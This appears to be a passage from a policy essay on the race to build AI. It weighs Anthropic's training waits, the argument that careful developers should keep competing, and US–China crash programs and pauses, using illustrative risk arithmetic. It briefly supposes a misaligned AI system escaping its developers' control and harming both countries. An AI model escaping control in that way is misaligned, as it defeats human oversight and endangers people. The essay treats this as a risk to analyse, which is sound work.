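Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on better models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such a wait with the AI Futures Project's model and found that it delayed superintelligence by 37 days. This is probably more than the training delay achieves, because the wait recurs with every new model. Even a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, since researchers could keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good.

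These estimates measure how long dangerous capabilities are put off. They leave out any improvement in security or alignment that Anthropic makes during the six weeks, which was the stated purpose of the delay. If six weeks without training a new model delays progress by only two or three days, the American lead over China hardly shrinks. Anthropic could then repeat the delay several times without much risk of falling behind a Chinese developer, though it might lose ground to an American one.

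### If the careful developers stop

When accused of adding to the danger, most safety-minded people at AI companies reply that other developers will build powerful AI anyway. If the careful developers stop, they argue, less careful ones will lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues more fully that a leading company can show that safety measures are practical, and that competitors then copy them to attract staff and customers. Anthropic tells recruits who joined because of one of its safety practices to mention this to the companies they turned down. Amodei admits there is a real tension, because being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

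To test the argument, suppose that a careful developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster if it builds superintelligence first, and a careless one has a 15 percent chance. The careful company has a 60 percent chance of being first if it competes. If it drops out, the careless one is sure to win. The risk of disaster is then

- 15 percent if the careful company stops
- 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 percent if it continues

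Continuing looks clearly right if the careful company's presence doesn't add to the risk. But its presence may make everyone hurry, and the company should stop if that raises the risk for both developers by more than about two-thirds. If the risk doubled, for example, the total would be 18 percent.

The result depends heavily on the careful company's own risk. If that is 12 percent instead of 5, continuing gives a risk of 13.2 percent before allowing for haste, and an increase of just 14 percent in both risks cancels the benefit. Anyone who uses this argument needs good evidence that their own company is much safer than its competitors, which is easy to believe without evidence. This is partly why METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports matter.

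Every developer can also make the same argument about the others. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic estimates both the total risk from its models and the risk it adds given that other developers exist. The second estimate helps a company decide whether to stop alone. But if five companies are about equally likely to cause a disaster, each can truthfully report that quitting would change little, even though the danger would disappear if all five quit. A government that can restrain all of them should consider the total risk.

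The argument also compares continuing only with stopping, although slowing down is often the better choice. Amodei favors slowing down but rejects a pause as neither possible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His commitment to beating authoritarian states is absolute, but the commitment to stop applies only if he gives up on safe AI altogether. He attaches no probability to that condition. Arthur Compton, by contrast, named a limit of three in a million when he described the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

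Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. The benefit of slowing down depends on what people can do with the time. But the United States leads China by only about seven or eight months. It can use part of that lead for safety, though it would probably need a larger lead or an agreement with China to get a year or two.

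### Accidents that would harm both countries

If a Soviet missile had blown up in its silo, most of the victims would have been Soviet. A misaligned superintelligence could harm people in the United States or China just as badly, whichever country built it. Some nuclear mistakes could also have harmed the other side, since a Soviet launch on a false alarm would have hit the United States. But an AI system that escaped its developers' control could threaten both countries without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon.

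A rival that is hurrying may therefore cause an accident as well as win. This is a reason to stay ahead if the rival is less careful, but also a reason to avoid frightening it into hurrying and to help it prevent accidents.

In another invented case, China has a 20 percent chance of building superintelligence first, and the United States has an 80 percent chance. If China were first, it would have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The United States is twice as careful, so its risk would be 10 percent. The total risk of a disaster is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 percent. An American crash program halves China's chance of being first, to 10 percent, but haste raises both countries' accident risks by three-tenths, to 26 percent for China and 13 percent for the United States. The total risk rises to 0.1 × 26 + 0.9 × 13 = 14.3 percent.

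So the crash program makes an accident more likely even though it helps the more careful country win. It may still be worthwhile, because it lowers the chance that China wins without an accident from 16 percent to 7.4 percent, and the United States would suffer from that outcome too. The program is the right choice if a safe Chinese victory would be more than about a quarter as bad as an accident. Someone who expects such a victory to bring permanent Chinese rule over the world might well think it is that bad, but someone who expects it to bring a few months of Chinese leadership in AI should not.

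It also matters whether American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. That assumption would be much harder to defend if Hegseth's memo became the model for the whole American effort.

### Testing the case for a pause

People who want to stop AI development can make the opposite mistake by accepting weak evidence of danger at home and demanding strong evidence about a rival. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog at 90 kilometers an hour near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver must stop, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85. The comparison assumes that the canyon is close and leaves out other drivers. People who favor continuing development dispute both points.

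Evidence for rapid acceleration needs the same scrutiny as evidence against it. Cotra calculates that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers' own work much more, perhaps tenfold, because progress also depends on computing power that AI has not increased. She notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold speed-up. But METR had found that a staff survey was poor evidence when Anthropic used it to argue that the risk was low, and the same doubt applies to these reports.

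In January 2026, Amodei complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some people who had called for extreme action a few years earlier lacked the evidence to justify it. He has a point, but extreme action to beat China needs good evidence too.

The comparison formula also applies to a pause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an American pause would lower the chance of a disaster at home from 10 to 6 percent but raise China's chance of being first from 10 to 60 percent. If a Chinese victory, including the risk of a Chinese accident, is half as bad as the disaster, the pause removes 4 points of risk and adds the equivalent of 25. If China agreed to pause too, its chance might rise only to 15 percent. The pause would then be worthwhile, because it would add the equivalent of 2.5 points and still remove 4.

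Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they can without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows.

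Lifland's plan weighs both risks, but it still depends on American officials judging when it has become doubtful that they can continue the pause "without losing." They will restart too early and too fast if they overestimate China, and may lose the lead while negotiating if they underestimate it. They would therefore need good intelligence about Chinese AI from the first day of the pause, and would need to decide in advance what evidence would end it.
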